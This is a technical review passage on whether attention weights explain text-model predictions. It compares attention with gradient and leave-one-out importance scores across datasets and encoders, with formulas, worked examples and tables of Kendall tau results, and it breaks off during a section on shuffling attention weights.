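# Attention weights and gradient saliency as explanations of text models across tasks

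## How attention and gradients score the words of an input

Attention is a neural network component that combines the vectors of several words into one by taking a weighted average. The weights, called attention weights, are non-negative and sum to 1. Each word gets one weight, so a text can be shown as a heatmap with its words shaded by weight. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) shows such a heatmap for a film review that a classifier rated almost certainly negative. The word "waste" has a large weight, which readers might take, perhaps wrongly, as the reason for the negative rating.

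People have read attention this way since its invention. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced it so that a translation model would not have to encode a whole sentence in one vector, and they plotted the weights to see which source words mattered for each output word. When their model translated "European Economic Area" into French, the weights for "zone" fell on "Area", two words further along, as a human translator would have aligned them. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, called attention an important means of explaining how neural models work, at least in translation, summarisation and other tasks where parts of the output line up with parts of the input. Jain and Wallace quote the sentence without that qualification, as the common view in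 the field.

Recent papers still use attention to interpret models. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) adds an attention layer to a recurrent classifier and credits the layer with making the analysis more interpretable. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) cites the objections to treating attention as an explanation, then uses attention plots, alongside other scores, to study how language models use the passages they cite.

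The usual alternative to attention is gradient saliency, which scores a word by the derivative of the output with respect to the word's vector. This derivative measures how fast the output changes when the vector changes slightly. Like attention, gradient saliency gives one number per word, but the two sets of scores often disagree.

Arguments about heatmaps tend to run together three questions that can have different answers:

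1. Do attention patterns stay the same when the task changes?
2. Does the agreement between attention and gradients stay the same when the task changes?
3. Do predictions depend on the attention weights, so that other weights would have produced another output?

An attention layer that always put its weight on the previous word would have a perfectly stable pattern, but the model's output might not depend on that pattern. Attention could also track gradients closely on film reviews and hardly at all on news articles, even if the predictions for both depended on attention to the same degree.

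### From word vectors to attention weights

Most of the 2019 experiments used a recurrent classifier with a single attention layer. It turns a text of T words into a prediction as follows.

1. The model looks up an embedding x_t for each word, a list of numbers that it learned to associate with that word.
2. An encoder turns the embeddings into vectors h_1, …, h_T, one per position.
3. A small scoring function gives each h_t a number e_t. The "additive" version is e_t = u·tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q), where u, W_1 and W_2 are trained parameters and Q is the query, a vector standing for whatever the words should be relevant to.
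4. The softmax function turns the scores into weights: α_t = exp(e_t) / Σ_s exp(e_s).
5. The model averages the encoder vectors with those weights: h_α = Σ_t α_t h_t.
6. A classifier with weight vector θ computes the logit θ·h_α, and a sigmoid function squashes the logit into a probability. In a two-class task a positive logit means one class and a negative logit the other.

Jain and Wallace also tried a scoring function that takes the dot product of h_t and Q, divided by the square root of the vector length, and got broadly similar results.

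Because of step 4, a weight can be interpreted only relative to the rest of the text. Uniform attention, a control that gives every position the same weight, assigns each word 1/T. A weight of 0.05 is therefore about average in Jain and Wallace's film-review sentences, which run to 19 words, but a hundred times the average in their hospital discharge summaries on anaemia, which run to more than 2,000.

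Step 2 causes more trouble because a heatmap prints α_t over word t, but the model applied α_t to the encoder vector h_t, which may contain much more than word t. The standard encoder in these experiments is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and mixes information between words. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that each vector in their own recurrent encoder holds information about the whole input, with a strong focus on nearby words. The weight over "waste" is therefore a weight on "waste" and some unknown amount of its surroundings. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained models whose encoder does no mixing. It multiplies each embedding by a matrix and applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, so h_t depends on word t alone.

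Tasks differ most in the query. When the input is a single text, the query has nothing to represent. Q is then either a trained parameter or absent, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, and the model scores every text by the same fixed rule. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, give the equations for this case and for the other tasks described here. In natural language inference, the model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. The query is the encoder's last vector for the hypothesis and the weights fall on the words of the premise, so the same premise gets different weights under a different hypothesis. In question answering, the question supplies the query. In translation, the query is the current state of the decoder, the part of the model that writes the output.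 This state changes with every word written, so one sentence yields a table of weights with a row for each output word.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, extend this with self-attention. Each position's vector is multiplied by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The weight that position s gives to position t is computed from the dot product of the query at s and the key at t, and the weights are then used to average the values. Each layer runs many such computations in parallel, called attention heads, and each head produces an attention map, a table of the weights between all pairs of positions. Transformer classifiers often compute their prediction from the vector at a special marker at the start of the text. The marker's row in an attention map is the closest equivalent to the single list of weights in a recurrent model, but there is one such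 row for every head in every layer, so anyone using them as an explanation has to decide how to combine them.

### Scores from gradients and from deletion

An importance score is any number used to represent how much one input word mattered to one prediction. Researchers compute it from gradients in several ways, and the differences matter later in this report.

The oldest method uses the plain gradient. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) adapted it from computer vision. Near a given input, a complicated function f is approximately linear, and the derivative ∇f gives the coefficients. The derivative for word t is a vector with one entry per embedding dimension, and the vector's magnitude is the word's score. This approximation can mislead. On the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the gradients of a simple recurrent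 network were large only in the second clause. Yet the network classified the sentence as very negative, and it labelled the second clause positive when given that clause alone. The first clause must therefore have determined the negative classification, even though its gradients were very small.

Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the embedding itself:

x_t·∇_{x_t} f

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived gradient times input by taking the derivative with respect to the word itself, whereas ordinary training stops at the embedding. A program can represent a word as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at that word's entry and 0 everywhere else. The derivative at the entry containing the 1 equals the dot product above. Bastings and Filippova describe the plain gradient as a measure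 of sensitivity, meaning how much the output would respond to a change at that position, and gradient times input as a measure of saliency, meaning how much the word there contributes. Gradient times input can also be negative, for a word that pushes the output down.

Both scores break down when the function has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it does all its climbing before x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is the score of the only input there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′ (for text, usually embeddings of all zeros), averages the gradients met on the straight line from there to the real input, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

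(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂x_i da

In the one-variable case, the gradient is 1 over half the path and 0 over the other half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Computing them takes between 20 and 300 passes through the network, whereas the plain gradient takes one.

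Leave-one-out avoids derivatives by deleting a word, running the model again, and recording how much the output changed. The 2016 erasure study by Li and colleagues scored words by the change in the log-probability of the correct label. Some scores were negative. For example, "skip" scored −0.83 in the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", because the BiLSTM did better without it. A sentence with a word missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and as Bastings and Filippova note, the output may change for that reason alone.

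Attention erasure is a narrower test than deleting a word. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set one or more attention weights to zero, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and compare the new output with the old one. Without rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink towards zero, unlike the vectors the classifier was trained on. The encoder vectors don't change, so in a BiLSTM, erasing the weight on "waste" leaves any traces of the word that the encoder has already mixed into the neighbouring vectors. Deleting the word removes those traces too. Serrano and Smith chose the weaker intervention to separate the attention layer from the encoder beneath it.

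### Faithfulness, plausibility and measures of agreement

People who read film reviews would find "waste" a good explanation of a negative verdict, but that doesn't show whether the model relied on the word. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. An explanation can have either property without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of how the model produced it.

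Jacovi and Goldberg also explain why user studies cannot settle whether a heatmap is faithful. A system could highlight random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, although the heatmaps had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also want faithfulness measured on a scale, since any summary of a large network will be wrong about some inputs. They observe that a heatmap can be faithful only if the words contribute more or less independently of one another. This condition may not hold in a sentence containing "not" or "though".

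What remains is to compare a heatmap with other quantities computed from the same model. Serrano and Smith read the heatmap as a ranking, in which a word with more attention is supposed to matter more to the output. The standard way to compare two rankings is Kendall tau. Take every pair of words, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D), and compute, for n words without ties,

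τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The result ranges from −1 for reversed rankings, through 0 for unrelated rankings, to 1 for identical rankings. Every pair of words counts equally, even if both words hardly matter.

Two further measures compare probability distributions. Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference, ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|, and serves here for model outputs. With two classes it is simply the change in the probability of either one. Jensen-Shannon divergence first averages the two distributions into m = (p + q)/2 and then computes

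½ Σ_i p_i ln(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ_i q_i ln(q_i/m_i)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is symmetric and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when they do not overlap. Jain and Wallace use it to compare attention weights, and Serrano and Smith use it to compare outputs.

### The gradient score when the encoder does not mix words

For the non-mixing encoder it is possible to write the gradient score down exactly, and the formula shows where attention and gradients must agree and where they are free to differ. Leave out bias terms, so that h_t = ReLU(W x_t). The logit z is then a sum with one term per word:

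z = θ·h_α = Σ_t α_t (θ·h_t)

Now hold the attention weights fixed and differentiate. Word t affects z only through its own term. ReLU keeps some coordinates of W x_t and zeroes the others, so in the neighbourhood of x_t the encoder just multiplies by a matrix W_t, which is W with some rows set to zero, and h_t = W_t x_t. Hence

∇_{x_t} z = α_t W_tᵀθ

and the dot product with the embedding gives

x_t·∇_{x_t} z = α_t θ·(W_t x_t) = α_t (θ·h_t)

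Jain and Wallace differentiate the probability instead of the logit used in this derivation, but this only multiplies every word's score by the same number. They also take the absolute value, so their gradient score is proportional to α_t |θ·h_t|. The first factor is the attention weight, and the second, which the heatmap omits, measures how strongly the classifier responds to the vector at that position. A word with θ·h_t = 0 contributes nothing to the logit, however much attention it has.

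The choice of gradient method can change how the words are ranked. The plain gradient has length α_t ‖W_tᵀθ‖. Without the ReLU, W_t is the same matrix for every word, so the plain gradient ranks the words exactly as attention does, for any text and task. Gradient times input can rank them differently. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline, computed on the logit with attention fixed, give α_t (θ·h_t) again, because the gradient is constant along the path.

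Holding attention fixed is a decision too. Jain and Wallace defend it on the ground that the heatmap shows the weights as they are, so the relevant question is how the output responds to a word given the attention it already has. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out what happens otherwise, for a classifier with one layer of transformer-style attention. In the notation used here and for a single head, with value vectors v_t, value and key matrices W_v and W_k, query q, and d the length of the query, the full gradient is

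α_t W_vᵀθ + (α_t/√d) [θ·(v_t − Σ_s α_s v_s)] W_kᵀq

The first term is the fixed-attention gradient. The second term arises because changing the word also changes its key, and therefore the weight the word receives. This term is zero when the word's value vector equals the weighted average of the value vectors in the text, because giving the word more weight then leaves the average unchanged. Both terms contain α_t. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why attention and gradients correlate at all, but they warn that deeper models need not behave this way.

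They also stress that attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word counted for or against a prediction. In one of their sentiment examples, gradient times input marked "questionable" as counting against a positive prediction. Attention gave "questionable" a high weight without a sign and ranked "popular" above it, which disagreed with every other method they tried.

### A worked example with three words

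Suppose a non-mixing classifier reads a text of three words and produces these numbers.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight α_t | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Classifier response θ·h_t | 0.1 | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| Gradient times input, with sign | 0.06 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Logit after attention erasure | 0.625 | −0.20 | 0.567 |
| Change in the logit | +0.315 | −0.510 | +0.257 |

The logit is 0.06 + 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.31, a weakly positive prediction with a probability of 0.58. A heatmap of the attention weights ranks the words in the order 1, 2, 3. The gradient score, which ignores the sign, ranks them 2, 3, 1. Both rankings place word 2 above word 3, but they order the other two pairs differently, so Kendall tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

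Attention erasure gives yet another order: 2, 1, 3. Only the removal of word 2 flips the decision, taking the probability from 0.58 to 0.45, a total variation distance of 0.13. The gradient score picked out that word and attention did not. Below the top place, though, attention did better, because erasing word 1 moves the logit further than erasing word 3. The reason lies in the rescaling. A little algebra shows that erasing word t changes the logit by

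(α_t / (1 − α_t)) × (z − θ·h_t)

The gradient score measures a word's response relative to zero, so word 1, at 0.1, is negligible. Erasure measures the response relative to the current logit of 0.31. Word 1 is below that logit and has 60 per cent of the weight, so removing it lets the strongly positive word 2 dominate. Attention and the gradient each order one pair of words differently from erasure, so both have a tau of +0.33 against the erasure ranking.

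Replacing the learned attention weights with uniform ones would also flip the decision, moving the logit to −0.13, even though the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights is only about 0.05, out of a maximum of 0.69.

In this model leave-one-out would give the same figures as attention erasure, since deleting a word leaves the other vectors and their scores alone and the softmax does the rescaling. A BiLSTM breaks that equality. It also breaks the tidy gradient formula, because word t now affects the vector at every position s, and its score with attention held fixed becomes the absolute value of

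Σ_s α_s x_t·∇_{x_t}(θ·h_s)

A word that gets almost no attention can still have a large gradient score if it affects the output through its neighbours' representations. Measurements on trained models are needed to show how much this makes the two rankings differ.

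## How closely attention matches gradients from one dataset to the next

Jain and Wallace measured how closely the attention and gradient rankings match on twelve datasets. Seven take a single text as input: film-review sentences (SST) and whole film reviews (IMDB), both classified by sentiment; tweets, classified by whether they mention an adverse drug reaction; hockey and baseball posts from 20 Newsgroups; business and world stories from AG News; and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one for detecting diabetes and one for telling chronic from acute anaemia. The other five take two texts. CNN pairs a news article with a sentence that is missing a name. The three bAbI tasks pair a question with a short artificial story, and the answer depends on one, two or three of the story's sentences. SNLI pairs two sentences for natural language inference.

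For each dataset, Jain and Wallace trained a BiLSTM and the non-mixing model, whose encoder they call "average". They then applied four steps to every text in the test set.

1. Run the model and record the attention weights and the output.
2. Score each word by the absolute value of gradient times input, holding the attention weights fixed.
3. Score each word by leave-one-out, with total variation distance as the measure of change.
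4. Compute Kendall tau between the attention weights and each of the two sets of scores.

Each text therefore has its own tau. The table gives the mean tau over the test set, or a range where the means differ between classes. The last column gives the share of texts whose BiLSTM tau with gradients was statistically significant.

| Dataset | Words per text | BiLSTM, gradients | Averaging encoder, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Significant |
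|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 | 58–59% |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 | 99–100% |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 | 74–77% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 | 31–48% |
| AG News | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 | 81–93% |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 | 100% |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 | 100% |
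| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 99% |
| bAbI 1 | 8 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 46% |
| bAbI 2 | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 57% |
| bAbI 3 | 421 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 93% |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 | 46–57% |

For a given τ, a share (1 + τ)/2 of word pairs come in the same order in both rankings. For the BiLSTM, that share is about 70 per cent on SST and 55 per cent on 20 Newsgroups, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. For the averaging encoder, it ranges from 74 per cent on CNN to 92 per cent on bAbI 2.

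Agreement between attention and gradients varies with the dataset, but it also depends on the encoder. bAbI 2 has nearly the lowest agreement under the BiLSTM and the highest, 0.84, under the averaging encoder. The newsgroup posts have the lowest agreement under the BiLSTM but are unremarkable under the averaging encoder. The 0.84 deserves some suspicion, because the averaging models did markedly worse at question answering and the one trained on bAbI 2 often gets the answer wrong.

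Jain and Wallace suggest that attention and gradients agree more when a few words strongly indicate the class, as in the tweets and the diabetes summaries. The diabetes averages don't fit this well, because tau is lower for the diabetes class, which has such words (0.38), than for the other class (0.47).

In a follow-up on hospital records, *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) repeated the gradient comparison on five tasks with notes of roughly 2,600 to 3,900 words. Mean tau ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 for the BiLSTM and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the averaging encoder. Tau differed even between two nearly identical tasks. Both were to predict whether a patient would return to one particular hospital with complications, one after a hip operation and the other after a knee operation. The notes were nearly equal in length, yet the BiLSTM's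 mean tau was 0.24 and 0.33 for the two classes of hip patients, and 0.38 and 0.49 for the two classes of knee patients. A gap of 0.1 between two rows of the table may therefore have little to do with the kind of task.

### Why weak correlations in long texts are significant

SST and IMDB have almost the same mean tau, but about 59 per cent of the SST sentences pass the significance test against practically all the IMDB reviews. Jain and Wallace put this down to length. When two rankings of n words are unrelated, tau scatters around zero with a standard deviation of

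√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

At the usual 5 per cent level, a text of 19 words needs a tau of about 0.33 to count as significant. A text of 179 words needs 0.10, and one of 2,188 words needs only 0.03. The threshold for a newsgroup post of average length is 0.12, close to the average tau on that dataset, and somewhat under half the posts pass. So a significant result on a discharge summary rules out a complete lack of relation between attention and gradients, which is a low bar. (The 8 words that Jain and Wallace list for bAbI 1 can hardly be the length of a whole story. A text that short would need a tau well above 0.5, and nearly half of the texts pass with an average of 0.23.)

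### Do unimportant words hide a better match?

Tau gives every pair of words equal weight, even though most words in most texts hardly matter. Suppose 3 words out of 20 matter, and attention and gradients rank those three identically at the top but order the other 17 at random. Of the 190 pairs, 136 contain only unimportant words, and their agreements and disagreements cancel out on average, so the expected tau is 54/190, or 0.28. With 10 important words in a text of 180, it drops to 0.11. Figures like those in the BiLSTM column could therefore occur even when the attention heatmap highlights every important word.

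Jain and Wallace acknowledge that noise among unimportant words can lower attention's correlation with gradients and leave-one-out, but they make two replies. First, the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet except on SNLI, those two measures agree with each other much better than either agrees with attention. On average, the tau between gradients and leave-one-out is more than 0.2 higher than the tau between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than the tau between attention and gradients. Second, attention matches leave-one-out much better in the averaging encoder than in the BiLSTM, by about 0.375 on average, although the texts contain the same unimportant words.

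These replies make it hard to attribute the whole result to noise, but attention could still match the other scores well at the top of the ranking. Gradients and leave-one-out both measure how one output responds to one word, so they may agree about tiny effects as well as large ones, but attention need not rank the negligible words in the same way. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might agree strongly with the other scores on the top few words only, but add that it is difficult to decide how many words to count.

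Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, consider tau misleading for this reason. They use Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, so a few large values dominate it. They found a mean correlation between attention and gradients in an ordinary LSTM of 0.80 on IMDB, 0.71 on SST and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups. The newsgroup posts move from last place in Jain and Wallace's table to second among fourteen datasets. The change of scale cannot account for this, since a Pearson correlation of 0.72 would correspond to a tau of about 0.51 if both sets of scores followed bell curves. Some of the difference may come from the model, since the equations of Mohankumar and colleagues describe an LSTM that reads the text in one direction only. bAbI 2, at 0.16, stays at the bottom on either measure.

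The order of the datasets is unstable even when agreement is measured with tau. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) trained BiLSTMs on three of the same datasets with the same preprocessing, and scored words by the length of the plain gradient. Their mean tau was 0.36 on IMDB, close to the earlier figure, but 0.25 on SST and 0.24 on 20 Newsgroups. The standard deviations for SST and 20 Newsgroups were as large as the means.

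### Encoders that mix words

Jain and Wallace attribute the weak match between attention and gradients to mixing in the BiLSTM, which lets a word affect the output through the vectors at other positions as well as its own.

If this is right, attention should match the importance of the encoder vectors much better than the importance of the words. Meister and colleagues found that, for BiLSTMs with ordinary softmax attention, tau between attention and gradients on the three datasets was 0.24 to 0.36 for the words and 0.77 to 0.80 for the encoder vectors.

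This comparison is nearly circular because, with attention held fixed, the derivative of the logit with respect to h_t is α_t θ, whose length ranks positions exactly as attention does. Deleting encoder vectors is a better test, because the effect also depends on what each vector contains. The effect of these deletions had a tau with attention of 0.79 on IMDB, 0.70 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.49 on SST, while deleting words gave 0.31, 0.17 and 0.35. The explanation fits BiLSTMs, but it fits less well for the small transformers in the same study, which had two layers and one attention head. Their attention matched word gradients fairly closely (0.54 to 0.72) but barely matched the effect of deleting encoder vectors (0.05 to 0.16).

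Meister and colleagues also measured the mixing by calculating how evenly each encoder vector's gradients spread over the words of the text. The scale runs from 0, where a single word determines the vector, to 1, where all words affect it equally. BiLSTMs scored between 0.71 and 0.93.

Mixing might also explain some of the differences between datasets. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, estimated the mutual information between words and encoder vectors, which measures how much the vector at a position reveals about the word there. For frequent words in an ordinary BiLSTM, the estimate was 1.6 on 20 Newsgroups, 1.9 on AG News, 2.3 on SST, 2.5 on IMDB and 3.7 on the anaemia summaries. Of these five datasets, 20 Newsgroups also had the lowest tau in Jain and Wallace's experiment, and the anaemia summaries had the highest. AG News doesn't fit the pattern, since its tau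 is as high as SST's, and five datasets are a small sample. Still, if an encoder loses most of the information about the word at a position, attention there is unlikely to match that word's gradient.

Tutek and Šnajder then added a training penalty that pulls each encoder vector towards the embedding of its own word. The penalty increased the mutual information by a factor of about two or more on four of the five datasets. It also made predictions depend more strongly on the attention weights on most datasets. Tutek and Šnajder did not examine its effect on the correlation with gradients.

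### Training an LSTM to keep its vectors distinct

Mohankumar and colleagues changed the encoder and measured the correlation between attention and gradients. They started from the observation that an LSTM's encoder vectors point in similar directions. They quantified this with conicity, the average cosine between each vector in a text and the mean of all the text's vectors. A conicity of 1 means that all the vectors point the same way. Ordinary LSTMs scored 0.43 to 0.77, while vectors with random directions in the same spaces scored 0.02 to 0.30. When the vectors lie in a narrow cone, almost any set of attention weights produces nearly the same weighted average, so the output is unlikely to depend much on the weights.

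They tried two remedies. The Orthogonal LSTM changes the network: after computing each new encoder vector, it subtracts the component that lies along the mean of the earlier ones. The Diversity LSTM keeps the standard network but changes the training objective to

prediction loss + λ × conicity

with λ set to 0.5 on most datasets, 0.2 on CNN and 0.1 on SNLI. The penalty cut conicity by 71 to 93 per cent. Accuracy changed by between −7.7 and +6.7 per cent, relative to the ordinary model.

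The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients was on average 64.84 per cent higher in the Diversity LSTM. This is an average of relative rises, and more than half of it comes from two datasets where the correlation started very low. It rose from 0.16 to 0.70 on bAbI 2 and from 0.19 to 0.58 on Quora question pairs, a paraphrase task. The median rise is about 31 per cent. In absolute terms, the mean correlation over the fourteen datasets rose from 0.54 to 0.76, which is still a large improvement.

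On SNLI, by contrast, agreement between attention and gradients fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with plain gradients and from 0.38 to 0.26 with integrated gradients. The penalty did reduce the conicity of the vectors, from 0.56 to 0.12, but this did not make attention match the gradients more closely.

The experiment is good evidence that the encoder causes much of the disagreement. It is weaker evidence that mixing in particular is responsible, because conicity measures how alike the vectors are, not which words they represent. An encoder that stored every word one position too late could have very low conicity and still produce a misleading heatmap. Conicity in the ordinary models also doesn't predict on which datasets attention and gradients agree poorly. The drug-reaction tweets and the newsgroup posts both have a conicity of 0.77, but Jain and Wallace's tau is 0.45 for the tweets and about 0.1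 for the posts. The CNN dataset has a low conicity, 0.45, and also a low tau.

Agreement on Quora was also poor in *Order in the Court* (2021), where Neely, Schouten and colleagues compared BiLSTM attention with integrated gradients on five datasets. They found a tau of 0.01 on Quora and 0.11 to 0.26 on the other four. They object to treating higher agreement as proof of a better explanation, and name Mohankumar and colleagues among those who do. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reports that other scoring methods agree only weakly with attention, both in BiLSTMs and in DistilBERT, a small transformer. In DistilBERT, those methods also mostly disagree with each other.

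### Sparse attention

Softmax never gives a word a weight of exactly zero, so a heatmap always shows some attention on words that don't matter. Sparsemax instead picks the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the raw attention scores, which often sets many weights to zero. A heatmap with five shaded words looks easier to read than one with two hundred, and several researchers have promoted sparse attention as more interpretable.

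Meister and colleagues tested this with a version of sparsemax that has an adjustable degree of sparsity. On IMDB, agreement between attention and the importance of words fell as sparsity rose. Their direct comparison of softmax with sparsemax is less uniform:

| Tau with word gradients | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
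| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

With sparsemax, attention agrees less with gradients in the transformers on all three datasets. In the BiLSTM, agreement falls slightly on IMDB, stays level on 20 Newsgroups and rises considerably on SST. Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may lead the encoder to spread information over more positions. Their measure of mixing gives this little support, since it was the same or slightly lower under sparsemax in nearly every case.

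Part of the drop in tau may come from ties. Words with zero weight tie in the attention ranking, but their gradients generally differ when the encoder mixes information between words, so the form of tau that Meister and colleagues use cannot reach 1. If attention gives zero weight to 80 per cent of the words in a long text, the highest possible value is about 0.6. Tau for the BiLSTM rises to between 0.97 and 0.99 when importance is measured on the encoder vectors instead of the words, because a vector with zero weight also has zero gradient and deleting it changes nothing. Sparse attention therefore identifies the vectors that the classifier used, but not the words that contributed to them.

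*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses sparsity for a different purpose. It makes attention sparse after a language model's main training, which simplifies maps of how the model's internal components affect one another.

### Attention and the information in the encoder vectors

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, compared attention with mutual information instead of gradients. They tested whether the vectors with the most attention carry the most information about the output. They grouped the vectors from a whole test set by attention rank, so that the highest-weighted vector from every text went into one group, the second-highest into the next, and so on. They then sorted each group's vectors into 50 to 200 clusters and estimated the mutual information between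 cluster and output. Finally, they compared the groups' order by attention with their order by mutual information, using a weighted Kendall tau that gives more weight to disagreements at the top.

The experiment used Jain and Wallace's datasets other than CNN, with three encoders (a BiLSTM, a convolutional network that mixes only neighbouring words, and one that does no mixing) and three ways of scoring attention. Agreement between attention and gradients averaged 0.80 for additive attention, 0.74 for "deep" attention, which computes the scores with a stack of layers, and 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention. It was highest, at 0.92, for the BiLSTM with additive attention.

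The combination that matched word gradients poorly in 2019 scores highest here. The two results are compatible because Wen and colleagues compare attention with the encoder vectors and never trace the information back to words, a limitation they state. Pooling also makes a high score easier to get, because the top-ranked vectors can be the most informative across thousands of texts even if attention misses the decisive position in many of them.

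Attention and gradients agreed less on question answering and inference than on classification, and the drop was largest for the encoder without mixing. Jain and Wallace found the reverse ordering of encoders. A likely reason is that a non-mixing encoder does badly on these tasks, so none of its vectors is very informative about the output.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the attention layer learns to find informative vectors or the encoder moves information to wherever attention falls. When they froze a trained BiLSTM and trained a new attention layer on top, tau stayed the same or rose slightly. When they fixed the attention weights and trained everything else, tau fell on every dataset, by 0.07 on SNLI and by as much as 1.70 on bAbI 1. So, at least outside SNLI, the attention layer learns to find the informative vectors.

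The weak result for dot-product attention is harder to interpret, because Jain and Wallace had found the two scoring functions broadly comparable. Wen and colleagues noticed that models with a low tau tended to have nearly uniform weights, whose order means little. With a sharper, randomised form of softmax, tau stayed level or rose in 85 of 99 models. Tutek and Šnajder had also found that dot-product attention always ended up with uniform weights when they used their software's default starting values, and that other starting values fixed the problem. Such details of training may explain some of the gap between scoring functions.

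### A language model in 2026

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, combined a language model's many attention maps into a single list with one weight per token (a word or piece of a word). For each token, they averaged the attention it receives from all later positions in each head, multiplied this by the size of the vector the head passes on from that token, and added the results across heads. They compared these weights with the size of the full derivative of the model's outputs with respect to each token. This derivative includes the token's effect on the attention weights themselves.

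On 85 documents, the attention and gradient rankings for Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open-weight model with half a billion parameters, had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.635. Spearman correlation compares rankings, as tau does, but usually gives higher values, and 0.635 corresponds to a tau of roughly 0.45. Agreement was lowest on proceedings of the European Parliament, much of which is not in English. Pairing the attention from one document with the gradients from another gave a correlation of only 0.02, so position in the text does not produce the match.

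When the weights are not multiplied by vector size, the correlation drops to 0.534. This fits the formula for the averaging classifier, where the weight is only one factor in the gradient score.

Maiorca and colleagues also computed gradients for four Mamba models, which predict text without attention, and compared them with the average attention pattern of 67 other language models on the same documents. The correlation was 0.42 to 0.47, only slightly lower than the 0.50 for Qwen's own gradients. Evidently, gradients can agree with attention even when they come from a model without it, because both depend on which words in a text are useful for predicting the rest.

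## What happens to a prediction when the attention weights are changed

Researchers test whether a prediction depends on the attention weights by changing the weights in a trained model and checking whether the output changes. A correlation between two sets of scores cannot show this dependence. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if a heatmap explains a prediction, a very different heatmap should come with a different prediction, and they found that it often doesn't. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace had changed the weights and to the idea that a prediction has only one explanation.

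### Shuffling the weights

For each test text, Jain and Wallace ran the model once and kept its encoder vectors. They then randomly shuffled the attention weights among positions 100 times, recomputing the output each time. A text's score is the median change in output, measured as total variation distance.

In the film review where "waste" has a large weight, shuffling the attention weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace plotted each text's median change against its largest attention weight. With the BiLSTM, the output hardly changed for many texts in which one word had most of the attention, even though a shuffle nearly always moves that weight to another word and so should change the output a lot.

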